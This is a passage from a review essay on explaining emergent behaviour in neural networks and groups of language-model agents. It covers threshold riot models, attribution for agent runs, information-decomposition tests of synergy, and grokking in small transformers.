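| 0 for one person, 1 for the other 99 | 0.99 | 100 |

The crowd in which everybody has threshold 1 comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Every member is keen to riot but will join only after one other person has, so no riot starts.

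We can also calculate exact local explanations for these people. Each person's decision has one input, the number of others who are rioting, and we can use zero as the baseline. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, everybody ends up with 99 other rioters around them. This input gets a score of 1 for 99 people, because it changes their output from "stay out" to "join", and a score of 0 for the person who would have rioted anyway.

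The crowd in the last row of the table has the same scores as the original crowd. Changing one threshold from 1 to 2 leaves only one rioter in the original crowd, but in the last-row crowd all 100 people still riot, because 98 others join the person who starts and the changed person then joins them. Even a complete and exact set of local scores is therefore not enough to predict how a group would respond to a small change in one member.

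The scores leave out how each person would have acted with a different number of rioters, which determines whether the riot spreads. This differs from the way additive scores lose interactions between inputs, because each person's decision here has only one input. Everybody joins only if, for every L from 0 to 99, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. This condition applies to the whole distribution, so no single decision can meet or break it alone.

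Granovetter used the example to criticise theories that explain a crowd's behaviour by the norms and motives of its members. He argued that an explanation usually needs those motives but also needs a model of how they combine. He imagined newspapers blaming the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The example does depend on people who follow their thresholds perfectly. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed rule with a probability of joining:

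p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the current level of rioting, both as percentages of the group, and m sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, people depart from the fixed rule about 3% of the time on average. Each group had 100 people, with thresholds drawn from a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, which Granovetter had identified as a critical point. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest did not. With the small amount of randomness, all the groups reached full participation within 25 steps, because chance decisions carried them across gaps in the distribution of thresholds.

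Randomness helped much less in groups of ten, and only modestly in groups of 100 with evenly spread thresholds like those in the original example. Language-model agents usually answer with some randomness, so a large group of them may be less fragile than the 100 people in the square. But randomness does not always free a trapped group, since the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' trapped groups also responded probabilistically.

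### An experiment on failed runs

Chaduvula and colleagues tried to show by experiment that attribution suits single predictions but not agents' runs. For single predictions, they trained two classifiers on the easy task of separating advertisements for IT jobs from other job advertisements. They then altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the ranking of important words stayed the same. The correlation of 0.86 mentioned earlier came from a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of word counts into a probability. The rankings for a small neural network were less stable, with a correlation of only 0.61. Stability is a limited test, since a method that always returned the same ranking would get a perfect score.

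The agents worked on 50 airline customer-service tasks using OpenAI's o4-mini and 33 web tasks using GPT-4.1. GPT-5 then read the log of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked violations of six rules, such as choosing a suitable tool and keeping a consistent record of the state of the task. In the airline runs, GPT-5 found errors in tracking the state in 53% of failures and 19% of successes. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without one succeeded 73.5% of the time.

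To apply SHAP, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no labels, one per rule, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. SHAP ranked three labels well above the rest: whether the agent's actions fitted the goal, whether it tracked the state consistently, and whether it used tools correctly. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can summarise what matters across many runs but can't locate the failure in a particular run, whereas reading the log can.

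The setup made this result almost inevitable. The six labels contain no information about individual steps, so no method could have used them to find the step at which a run failed, whereas GPT-5 had the whole log. SHAP was also explaining the regression on GPT-5's judgements, not the agent itself. A fairer test would apply attribution to what the agent received at each step, then check both methods against runs with known errors.

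The results from the logs are also correlations, as Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge, although they write in their abstract that state-tracking errors reduce the probability of success by 49%. A difficult task could cause both state-tracking errors and failure. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), but it presumably didn't help the agents succeed. The researchers suggest that those agents were attempting more complex operations. A similar hidden cause might explain the state-tracking result.

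The figures also conflict. The paper reports 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but the rates for state-tracking errors correspond to 6 of 31 successes and 10 of 19 failures. No whole number out of 22 gives the reported rate of 0.526 among failures. On the web tasks, the paper reports 2 successes in 33 runs, which is 6%, but also an accuracy of 17.39%. The accuracy might include partial credit for incomplete answers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

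If we accept the counts implied by the rates, an association as strong as the one for state tracking would arise by chance about 3% of the time by Fisher's exact test. With six rules, the chance of at least one such result is about 15% if the tests are independent. The evidence from the web tasks is weaker still. The paper describes choosing the wrong tool as a "hard blocker" because it occurred in 15 of the 31 failures and neither of the two successes. But if those 15 violations were distributed at random among the 33 runs, there would be a 29% chance that neither success had one.

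The experiment therefore provides little evidence against attribution. The better reason to treat a failed run as something to explain separately is that a correct explanation of the final action can leave the original mistake unexplained, as in the Tuesday example.

### Models, systems and complete knowledge

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the model so narrowly that even the code that picks a token from its probabilities belongs to the system. A model-level explanation accounts for those probabilities, but not for actions the system carries out, such as booking a flight. They expect model-level explanations to be insufficient when the system runs the model in a loop or combines several models. For instance, a feature inside the model might only point to a process elsewhere in the system. They also mention flocks of birds and markets, whose behaviour may be hard to understand by analysing the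 members one at a time.

They are defending mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks, so they are conceding a limit of their own field. They think researchers could in principle look for causal mechanisms in whole systems, and they regard the field's focus on models as a historical accident. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by considering deployment. They warn that small errors early in a plan can spread through the tasks that depend on it, and they want developers to build in oversight from setting goals to evaluating outcomes. They argue from the design of such systems and do not measure how often existing methods fail.

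*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) argues more generally that one can understand every component of a system and still fail to predict what the system does. For example, Newton's equations govern three bodies that attract one another, but no general formula gives their paths, which can only be approximated step by step. Sarkar adds that knowledge of the components may not even be necessary, and gives the same example as Krakauer and colleagues, the flow of water. He concludes that a network's parameters and activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation.

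The three-body analogy is weaker for prediction than for explanation, because anyone with a model's weights can predict its output for a given input by running it. They can also predict a run if the tools and the random choices are the same. But a full simulation can still be too detailed to take in, as Bedau warned. The water example is more useful here because the riot, like water, has a large-scale variable that matters, the distribution of thresholds.

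### Whether the explanation is in the model

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, question whether a model contains an explanation at all. They draw on the philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that an observer, an instrument and the thing observed are not separate before the observation but take shape together. They argue that most explainable AI wrongly assumes that the thing to be explained exists inside the model, that researchers can discover it, and that the tools and the people using them have little effect on what they find. In their view, meaning emerges when a person examines a model with a particular tool in a particular setting, so they use "emergent" to describe the interpretation rather than the model's behaviour.

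In one example from Morreale and colleagues, researchers grouped several internal features of a language model under the label "Michael Jordan", although some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. Morreale and colleagues see such labels as human ideas imposed on an approximation of the model. They also describe SHAP as a simplified reflection that flattens what the model does. They would like interfaces to present several explanations, even conflicting ones, and let people work through them.

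Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite position. They believe that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which is its internal computations. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations. But they accept that the best explanation also depends on the concepts a person starts with and what that person wants to use the explanation for.

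The two sides therefore agree that people's purposes affect which explanation they look for, but disagree about whether anything in the model makes one explanation right and another wrong. The Michael Jordan example seems to support Ayonrinde and Jaburi. It counts against the label only because there is a fact about what the internal features respond to, which anyone can check by running the model.

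An explanation does depend on our purpose, because we choose whether to compare a model with a smaller one or a failed run with a successful one. Once we have chosen, the answer no longer depends on us. For example, changing the threshold from 1 to 2 in the original crowd stops the riot regardless of who is observing it.

### What it would take to combine local explanations

One reply is that explanations of single steps can add up to an explanation of a run. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) treats an agent's whole history as a list of components, such as messages, tool results and the agent's own actions, to explain how each contributed to what the agent did. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) turns this into a ranking task, in which a method has to find the components that led to a particular behaviour. In the flight example, we could trace the booking to the note containing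 "Thursday", then trace the note to step 4.

Chaduvula and colleagues accept that SHAP or LIME can be informative for a single step. They say that explaining a whole run would also require a list of the actions the agent could have chosen, the state its choice depended on, and a mechanism for combining the explanations of different steps. They do not supply this mechanism, which is the difficult part.

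An explanation of a run would have to show that what happened at one step affected later ones. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit within a run, warns that signs of progress such as completed subgoals may correlate with success without having caused it. The explanation would have to show that later decisions used information from the step. That information may also pass through something outside the model. If an agent edits a file and reads it again ten steps later, the explanation has to trace the effect of the edit through the file.

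The most direct approach is to change a step and run the agent again from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a new action at step k, continues the run several times and measures how the probability of failure changes. But every later step also gets a new random draw. Suppose an agent greets the customer at step 1, picks the right date with probability ½ at step 2, and confirms the booking at step 3. In the run we want to explain, it picked the wrong date. Redrawing step 3 leaves the probability of failure at 1. Redrawing step 2 lowers it to ½, but so does redrawing step 1, because the agent then picks a date again.

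*Causal Agent Replay* therefore blames the latest step whose redrawing still makes a clear difference, which in this case is correctly step 2. However, the latest such step may not be where the mistake happened. If the agent had a fair chance of noticing the wrong date at step 20 and missed it, the rule would pick step 20. "Where did it go wrong?" can refer to step 20, the last point at which the run could be saved, or to step 2, where the error was made. It is also hard to assign blame when steps cause a failure only jointly, because their separate effects can add up to twice the total or vanish.

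The method also requires a lot of computation. With 20 repeats per step, a 100-step run needs 2,000 partial reruns, and an estimated failure rate near one half would still be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Repeating a run also requires returning its surroundings to their earlier state, which is easy for a simulated airline but impossible for a real customer.

For a smooth system without randomness, the chain rule of calculus combines local explanations. The effect of a small early change on the final result is the product of the slopes at each step along a path, added up over all the paths. This fails for the riot because each person's decision is flat except at the threshold, where it jumps. The slopes and their products are therefore zero almost everywhere, yet changing one threshold from 1 to 2 removes 99 rioters.

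The riot's outcome can be worked out by combining each person's full rule, meaning what they would do for every possible number of rioters. Similarly, Flint and colleagues reproduced whole groups in the naming game from one agent's responses to every possible history. A score for the one history an agent happened to have would not have been enough. Agents with long memories and open-ended conversations have far too many possible histories to list, so explaining groups of them would require a simpler description of the response rule and evidence that it holds in untested situations.

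Explaining an ability requires a comparison with the smaller model, and explaining more steps of one model's run does not provide it. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its training data to explaining a river's course by the motion of its water while ignoring the valley. An explanation would instead have to combine the effects of training on an enormous amount of text. He estimates that 1,000 people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

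## Measuring what the whole carries beyond its parts

Anyone who knew each person's threshold could work out whether the crowd in the square would riot. Nobody has such a complete set of rules for most networks and groups of agents, so researchers can only record what the parts do over time. They can still measure synergy, the information about an outcome that the parts provide only when taken together.

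Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour should be called emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They say AI researchers apply the word to language models, teams of agents and people working with AI without a shared criterion, so nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them.

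### Splitting information into four parts

Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about a variable Y, or its entropy H(Y), is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

With two sources X₁ and X₂, one can calculate what each reveals about the target Y and what both reveal together, but these totals don't show how much the sources overlap. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition to separate the overlap from the rest:

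I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is redundant information, which either source provides by itself. Un₁ and Un₂ are unique information, which only X₁ or only X₂ provides. Syn is available only from both together. Each source's own information is its unique part plus the redundant part:

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁ and I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule for one of them. A common choice is the minimum rule, which sets the redundancy to whatever the less informative source provides:

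Red = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

If Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, learning one of them leaves Y as uncertain as before. Each source alone therefore provides 0 bits of information about Y, but both together determine Y and provide 1 bit. The redundancy is min(0, 0) = 0, neither source has unique information, and the whole bit is synergy.

Now let X₁ and X₂ both be copies of a fair bit Y. Each provides 1 bit about Y, and together they also provide only 1 bit. The redundancy is min(1, 1) = 1 bit, so the other three parts are zero.

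Synergy depends on how often each combination of inputs occurs, unlike the interaction terms of a function. If the two inputs of an exclusive-or are always equal, the output is always 0, so there is no information to divide.

The number of parts grows very quickly with the number of sources, because some parts involve combinations of sources, such as information available either from source 1 or from sources 2 and 3 together. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. Researchers with larger systems therefore analyse pairs or triples and average the results, or calculate a single number for the balance of synergy and redundancy.

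### Three tests for emergence over time

Riedl and Rosas apply this to a system that changes over time by using its present state as the source and its state ℓ steps later as the target. They describe three tests from earlier work on emergence.

The test for **emergence capacity** uses the present states of two parts as the sources and the future state of both as the target. The pair passes if Syn > 0. Researchers can calculate Syn for every pair and take the median. The test needs no macro variable, but it misses any synergy that requires three or more parts.

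**Unique information.** This test concerns a particular macro variable V, such as an average:

Un(V at time t; parts at time t + ℓ | parts at time t) > 0

A variable V, calculated from all the parts, passes this test if it carries information about the future that no single part carries. V can't contain more information than all the parts together. Riedl and Rosas call this the most rigorous test, but it requires the full statistics of all the parts.

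**The practical score.** Here one asks how well V predicts its own future and subtracts what each of the n parts predicts about it:

Ψ = I(V at t; V at t + ℓ) − Σₖ I(part k at t; V at t + ℓ)

A positive score indicates synergy. Suppose a system has two bits and, at each step, replaces them with a random pair of the same parity (whether the two bits are equal). Let V be the parity. V predicts its own next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information, while neither bit alone predicts anything. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

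If three agents hold permanent copies of the same random bit, and V is that bit, V again predicts itself perfectly. But each agent also predicts V perfectly, so the score subtracts the same bit three times, giving 1 − 3 = −2.

If we put the two systems side by side and let V consist of both the shared bit and the parity, V predicts 2 bits of its own future. The three copies still predict 1 bit each and the individual parity bits predict nothing, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1. The system fails the test even though it contains one bit of synergy, so Riedl and Rosas treat a negative score as inconclusive.

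### Ten agents and a hidden total

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies the emergence-capacity test and the practical score to groups of language-model agents. The agents play a game that Goldstone and colleagues designed for people. In each round, every agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low. The agents don't see one another's guesses and aren't told the size of the group.

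Agents that all search in the same way tend to get stuck. If ten such agents must choose numbers that add up to 217, they end up alternating between 22 each, which makes 220, and 21 each, which makes 210. To win, seven of them could choose 22 while the other three choose 21.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
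- In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented character with a job, interests and a personality.
- In the theory-of-mind condition, the agents had characters too, and the prompt asked them to think about what others might guess and to adjust their own guesses "to complement the group".

For the analysis, Riedl compared each guess with an equal share of the target and classed the result as high or low. The macro variable was the group's total error.

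Short records can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared the scores with those from several null models. One swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which preserves the round's total but destroys stable roles. Another shuffles short blocks of rounds, which destroys longer patterns in time. A third uses simulated agents that follow binary search mechanically and win only if the target is divisible by the size of the group. Riedl removed the simulated agents' pattern from the data and checked whether any synergy remained.

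The practical score was slightly above its null in all three conditions. With linear time trends removed, the median excess was 0.07 bits, compared with about 1 bit of entropy in the macro variable. Only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, yet the combined test over all groups was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Either a small shift in many groups or poorly calibrated p-values could produce this pattern.

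About 32% of groups, tested individually, showed significant emergence capacity. The share was 37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas and only 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt, although only that prompt included a request for complementary guesses.

The ranking of the conditions also depended on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed linear trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups failed (p = 0.991). When Riedl removed the pattern of the mechanical agents instead, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl regards the second comparison as stricter, which is reasonable because it accounts for the strategy the prompt recommended. Still, this reversal makes it hard to say which prompt produces more synergy.

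The theory-of-mind prompt had a clearer effect on how predictable the groups were. It was the only condition in which three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error better than the null (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But adding the third agent barely improved on the prediction from the best pair. Riedl concludes that agents in these groups aligned with the common feedback, and that this pairwise alignment, not synergy among three or more agents, made the groups stable.

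Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups would win, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). The coefficient is in log-odds, so each extra unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio of winning for one unit of synergy by e^0.24, or about 1.27. Riedl's explanation is that a group needs enough redundancy for its members to pursue the same goal and enough synergy for them to contribute different things.

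This is a plausible account of the game, where ten agents must aim for one total with unequal guesses. But the result is a correlation, because Riedl randomised the prompts and not the levels of synergy. A separate analysis tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl also tested four other models, with mixed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash won most often, in 60% to 75% of games, but the combined test of its practical scores found no emergence (p = 0.66). A different test of the same scores found emergence in two of the three conditions. All these results come from one game, which Riedl chose because it rewards complementary behaviour, so they show that the method can be applied to agent groups but not how common synergy is in them.

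### Synergy among attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy inside language models. They treated attention heads as the parts, except in one model, where they used experts, which are sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. They gave the models prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and recorded the size of each head's output at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they calculated the synergy and redundancy that persisted from one token to the next. They then ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, and used the difference between each head's two ranks to determine which predominated.

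Synergy was dominant in the middle layers, and redundancy was dominant in the early and late ones. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In Pythia-1B, whose training checkpoints are public, it was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a "synergistic core" and compare them with regions of the human brain that combine information from different sources.

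They also tested whether these heads matter by switching heads off in order of synergy. This changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order, which they repeated five times. They then added random noise to the 25% most synergistic heads and tested the models on the MATH set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell much further than when they added noise to randomly chosen heads, and it fell least when they added noise to redundant ones.

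In a training experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, only half of the attention heads were updated at a time. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half beat training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the more redundant half by about 5.0, with five runs per condition. These figures are relative to the variation between runs, so even 5.0 could be a modest gain in percentage points. With supervised training, the choice of half made no significant difference.

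The interventions are better evidence than the correlations in Riedl's game, but they confound synergy with depth, because the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones are mostly near the input and output. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the two. The measurements also use only the size of a head's output, and two outputs of equal size can have completely different content. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

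*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by the same two quantities to decide which ones to switch off. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports that triples of heads in the first layer were redundant in all three models it covers. This is consistent with early layers being redundant, though the measure is similar but not identical, and the result doesn't bear on the middle layers.

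Switching combinations of heads on and off can give more specific results. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests GPT-2 on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. The experiment covers all 1,024 combinations of ten heads whose roles earlier researchers had identified. Three of the heads had almost no effect when changed one at a time but contributed substantially in pairs, so testing the heads singly would have missed part of the mechanism. The strongest synergy was between a type of head that continues repeated patterns and a type that suppresses the repeated name.

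### How the result depends on the analyst's choices

Riedl and Rosas accept that information theory does not determine what counts as a part, which target to use, how far ahead to look or how to measure redundancy. A part of a language model might be a neuron, a head or a whole layer. Like an interaction, the synergy between two inputs disappears if we treat them as one part.

Changing the target can have the same effect. In an example from Williams and Beer, the target is a variable with three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2. One source shows whether the value is 2, and the other shows whether it is 1. By their measure, the two sources have ⅓ bit of synergy. If the first source becomes the target and the original variable takes its place as a source, there is no synergy, because the original variable alone determines the new target.

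The amount of synergy depends on the rule for redundancy, even when everything else is fixed. Williams and Beer took the minimum separately for each possible outcome and then averaged. Applying the simpler minimum rule to the same example doubles the synergy to ⅔ bit.

Other rules start from different ideas. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps each source's own relationship with the target fixed and finds the least that the two sources could reveal together. Only what they reveal beyond this counts as synergy. Riedl and Rosas also describe a rule based on privacy, in which synergy is the most one could disclose about the target without giving away anything about either source alone. For two independent fair bits, the three rules give these amounts of synergy:

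| Target | Minimum rule | Least-joint-information rule | Privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of the two bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of the two bits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| The two bits themselves | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is a problem for the emergence-capacity test. If two agents ignore each other and each repeats its own previous choice, their joint future consists of the two bits they hold now. Each agent alone provides 1 bit about that future, and the two together provide 2. The minimum rule therefore sets the redundancy at 1 bit, leaves no unique information and assigns the remaining bit to synergy, so the pair passes the test without interacting.

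Riedl checked the results with two redundancy measures, the minimum rule and Williams and Beer's original. Both give 1 bit of synergy in this example, so comparing them can't reveal the problem. Shuffling blocks of rounds does not rule it out either, because shuffling breaks up each agent's own habits as well as any connection between agents. The heads' synergy ranks may have the same weakness, since a head whose output changes slowly resembles an agent that repeats itself.

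As a partial answer, Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to justify their choices on theoretical grounds, test several alternatives, and use a second redundancy measure that can disagree with the first. They also recommend checking the software on simple cases with known answers, including one that separates the minimum rule from the least-joint-information rule. This is good advice, but no rule is best in every respect. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that a well-known two-source decomposition cannot be extended to more sources without making some parts negative.

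### Whether synergy is necessary or sufficient

Synergy is not sufficient for emergence in any of the usual senses. A single exclusive-or gate has a full bit of synergy but is no more emergent than an AND gate, whose inputs also interact. Few people would call encryption emergent either, even though with a perfectly random key, neither the key nor the encrypted message alone reveals anything about the original text, while together they reveal all of it.

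Riedl and Rosas write in their abstract that behaviour is emergent "only if" it carries synergistic information, which makes synergy necessary but leaves open whether it is enough. They later write that the criterion "requires only Syn > 0" and treat a positive amount as enough. This later wording appears where they discuss a study by Riedl and Weidmann, in which people answered questions with an AI's help. People did better with the AI than alone, even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. Riedl and Rosas argue that neither partner alone could have supplied the improvement, so it must be synergy.

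That inference is hasty, because an AI that gives a wrong final answer may still supply a correct formula or rule out a wrong option. They also consider the objection that the AI only reminded people of something they already knew, and reply that this is synergy by definition, since the knowledge had no effect until the AI prompted it. That definition is so broad that a dictionary and a reader it reminds of something would also count as an emergent system.

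On the weaker claim, that synergy is necessary but not sufficient for emergence, measuring synergy can never show that a behaviour is emergent. It could show that a behaviour is not emergent, but only by ruling out all synergy. The practical tests can't do this for a large system, because the pairwise test misses larger combinations and a negative practical score is inconclusive.

Whether synergy is necessary for emergence is also debatable. Once a group in the naming game has settled on a letter, its agents resemble the three copies above, with plenty of redundancy and no synergy. Many researchers would still call the convention emergent because it arose from the agents' interactions. Riedl and Rosas could reply that one should measure synergy while the group is converging, when there may have been some. Whether the convention counts as emergent would then depend on the period measured,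 as well as on the parts and the target.

Riedl and Rosas agree that simpler measures are often useful and don't want to replace them, but argue that those measures can fail to distinguish synergy from redundancy. They also respond to the objection that attention heads, agents and human–AI teams have little in common, arguing that a shared measure lets researchers test whether findings from one carry over to another.

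They offer five conjectures of this kind, and have yet to test them:

- Grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy within a network.
- Models fail on tasks that require them to combine clues that are misleading separately. For example, a car wash 50 metres away sounds close enough to walk to, but the car has to get there too.
- Writing out intermediate steps helps because it spreads the work of combining information over many tokens.
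- Models do worse when instructions arrive over several messages because this makes it harder to process them jointly.
- Inputs that require reasoning about other minds increase activity in the synergistic core.

Each conjecture comes with a result that would count against it. For example, the car-wash idea would fail if a task's synergy were unrelated to models' accuracy.

### From detecting synergy to explaining it

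Detecting synergy does not explain it. Exclusive-or and its opposite, which returns 1 when the inputs match, both have 1 bit of synergy, so the amount of synergy doesn't distinguish two rules that always give opposite answers. A positive practical score also falls well short of the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues require, especially if the excess is only 0.07 bits. Riedl and Rosas treat the decomposition as a description of behaviour and advise researchers to support claims about mechanisms with interventions or fitted models.

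Riedl's work with Qwen3, a reasoning model, shows how much an emergence score can leave out. Most of the emergence tests on the Qwen3 groups were positive, but the agents often got stuck deliberating endlessly when the feedback seemed contradictory. For example, an agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and keep rereading the instructions instead of concluding that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl identified this from the agents' written reasoning, and made the runs more reliable by telling the agents to repeat their last guess if they noticed they had re-evaluated it more than once.

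## Explaining abilities from internal mechanisms and training

Riedl could tell why the Qwen3 agents got stuck from the reasoning the agents had written down. A network that suddenly learns to add produces no such record, but researchers can save copies of it during training and examine their internals. They look for the mechanism that produces the ability, then check the saved copies to see when it formed. If the mechanism was already growing while the test score stayed flat, the later jump in the score came at the end of a gradual process. The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough for people to check each step.

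### Steady progress behind a flat curve

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict the product of k bits in a string of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. This is exclusive-or extended to k inputs, and the network has to learn which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a triple with two correct bits and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than chance.

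The networks solved the puzzle anyway. With nearly all the designs, the error stayed at chance for a long time and then fell rapidly. Two results suggest that this drop was not the lucky end of a random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so a few of the million runs should have finished very early, but none did. Runs with the same initial weights also took similar amounts of time when they were trained on different examples.

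The gradient guides the network and contains information about the relevant bits from the start. For example, a single neuron might have five inputs, all with weight 1, and the answer might be the product of the first two bits. If training rewards outputs that correlate with the answer, then averaged over all 32 combinations of input bits, the first step raises each of the two relevant weights by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers each of the other three by 0.0625 times that rate. One neuron of this kind can't compute the product, but the step has already begun to separate the relevant bits from the others.

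Barak and colleagues could analyse one idealised network exactly. It divides the inputs into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of every block and multiplies the sums. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, while the irrelevant weights stay the same. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights therefore follow

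dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

If each block has 100 inputs, the 99 irrelevant ones add noise with a typical size of about 10. The accuracy is then roughly as follows:

| Time t | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.97 | 33 | over 99% |

By the halfway point, the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has risen by only about 0.2 percentage points. Barak and colleagues proved that, when k is at least 3, the share of training time such a network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

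A softer metric would not have removed this jump, because the loss stays flat too. Softer metrics did remove the jump for some of the abilities that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. Progress is visible here in how far the weights have moved from their starting values. Barak and colleagues call a quantity of this kind a hidden progress measure.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm a network had learned and used it to follow the network through training. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low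 until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

The finished network adds by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock face:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of a and b to get those of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
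3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from five frequencies.

A 12-hour clock shows why one frequency isn't enough. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 2 gets a score of 1, but the neighbouring answer, 3, gets 0.87. At a frequency five times as high, 2 still gets 1, while 3 gets −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for 3.

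Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies increased the loss substantially. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the other parts had been slightly harmful. These results show more than a match with the network's answers, which a lookup table could also achieve, and come closer to showing the match in intermediate steps that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require.

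The same operations provide two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the error that remains when only the five frequencies are kept. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Together they divide training into three phases:

- Until about pass 1,400, the network memorises the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies.
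- From 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation mechanism forms. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary loss barely changes on either set of pairs.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the network discards what it memorised, and only now does its performance on new pairs jump.

Weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, pushes the network from memorisation to rotation. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights, so once rotation works, the penalty favours dropping the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay between learning the training pairs and generalising disappeared.

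This explains the jump in that network well, but only in retrospect. Both measures depend on the frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have calculated them during the first training run. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

The mechanism also depends on how researchers build and train the network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums. Simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while transformers used far fewer. Half would be 56 here. A correct account of one network may therefore be wrong for another with the same ability.

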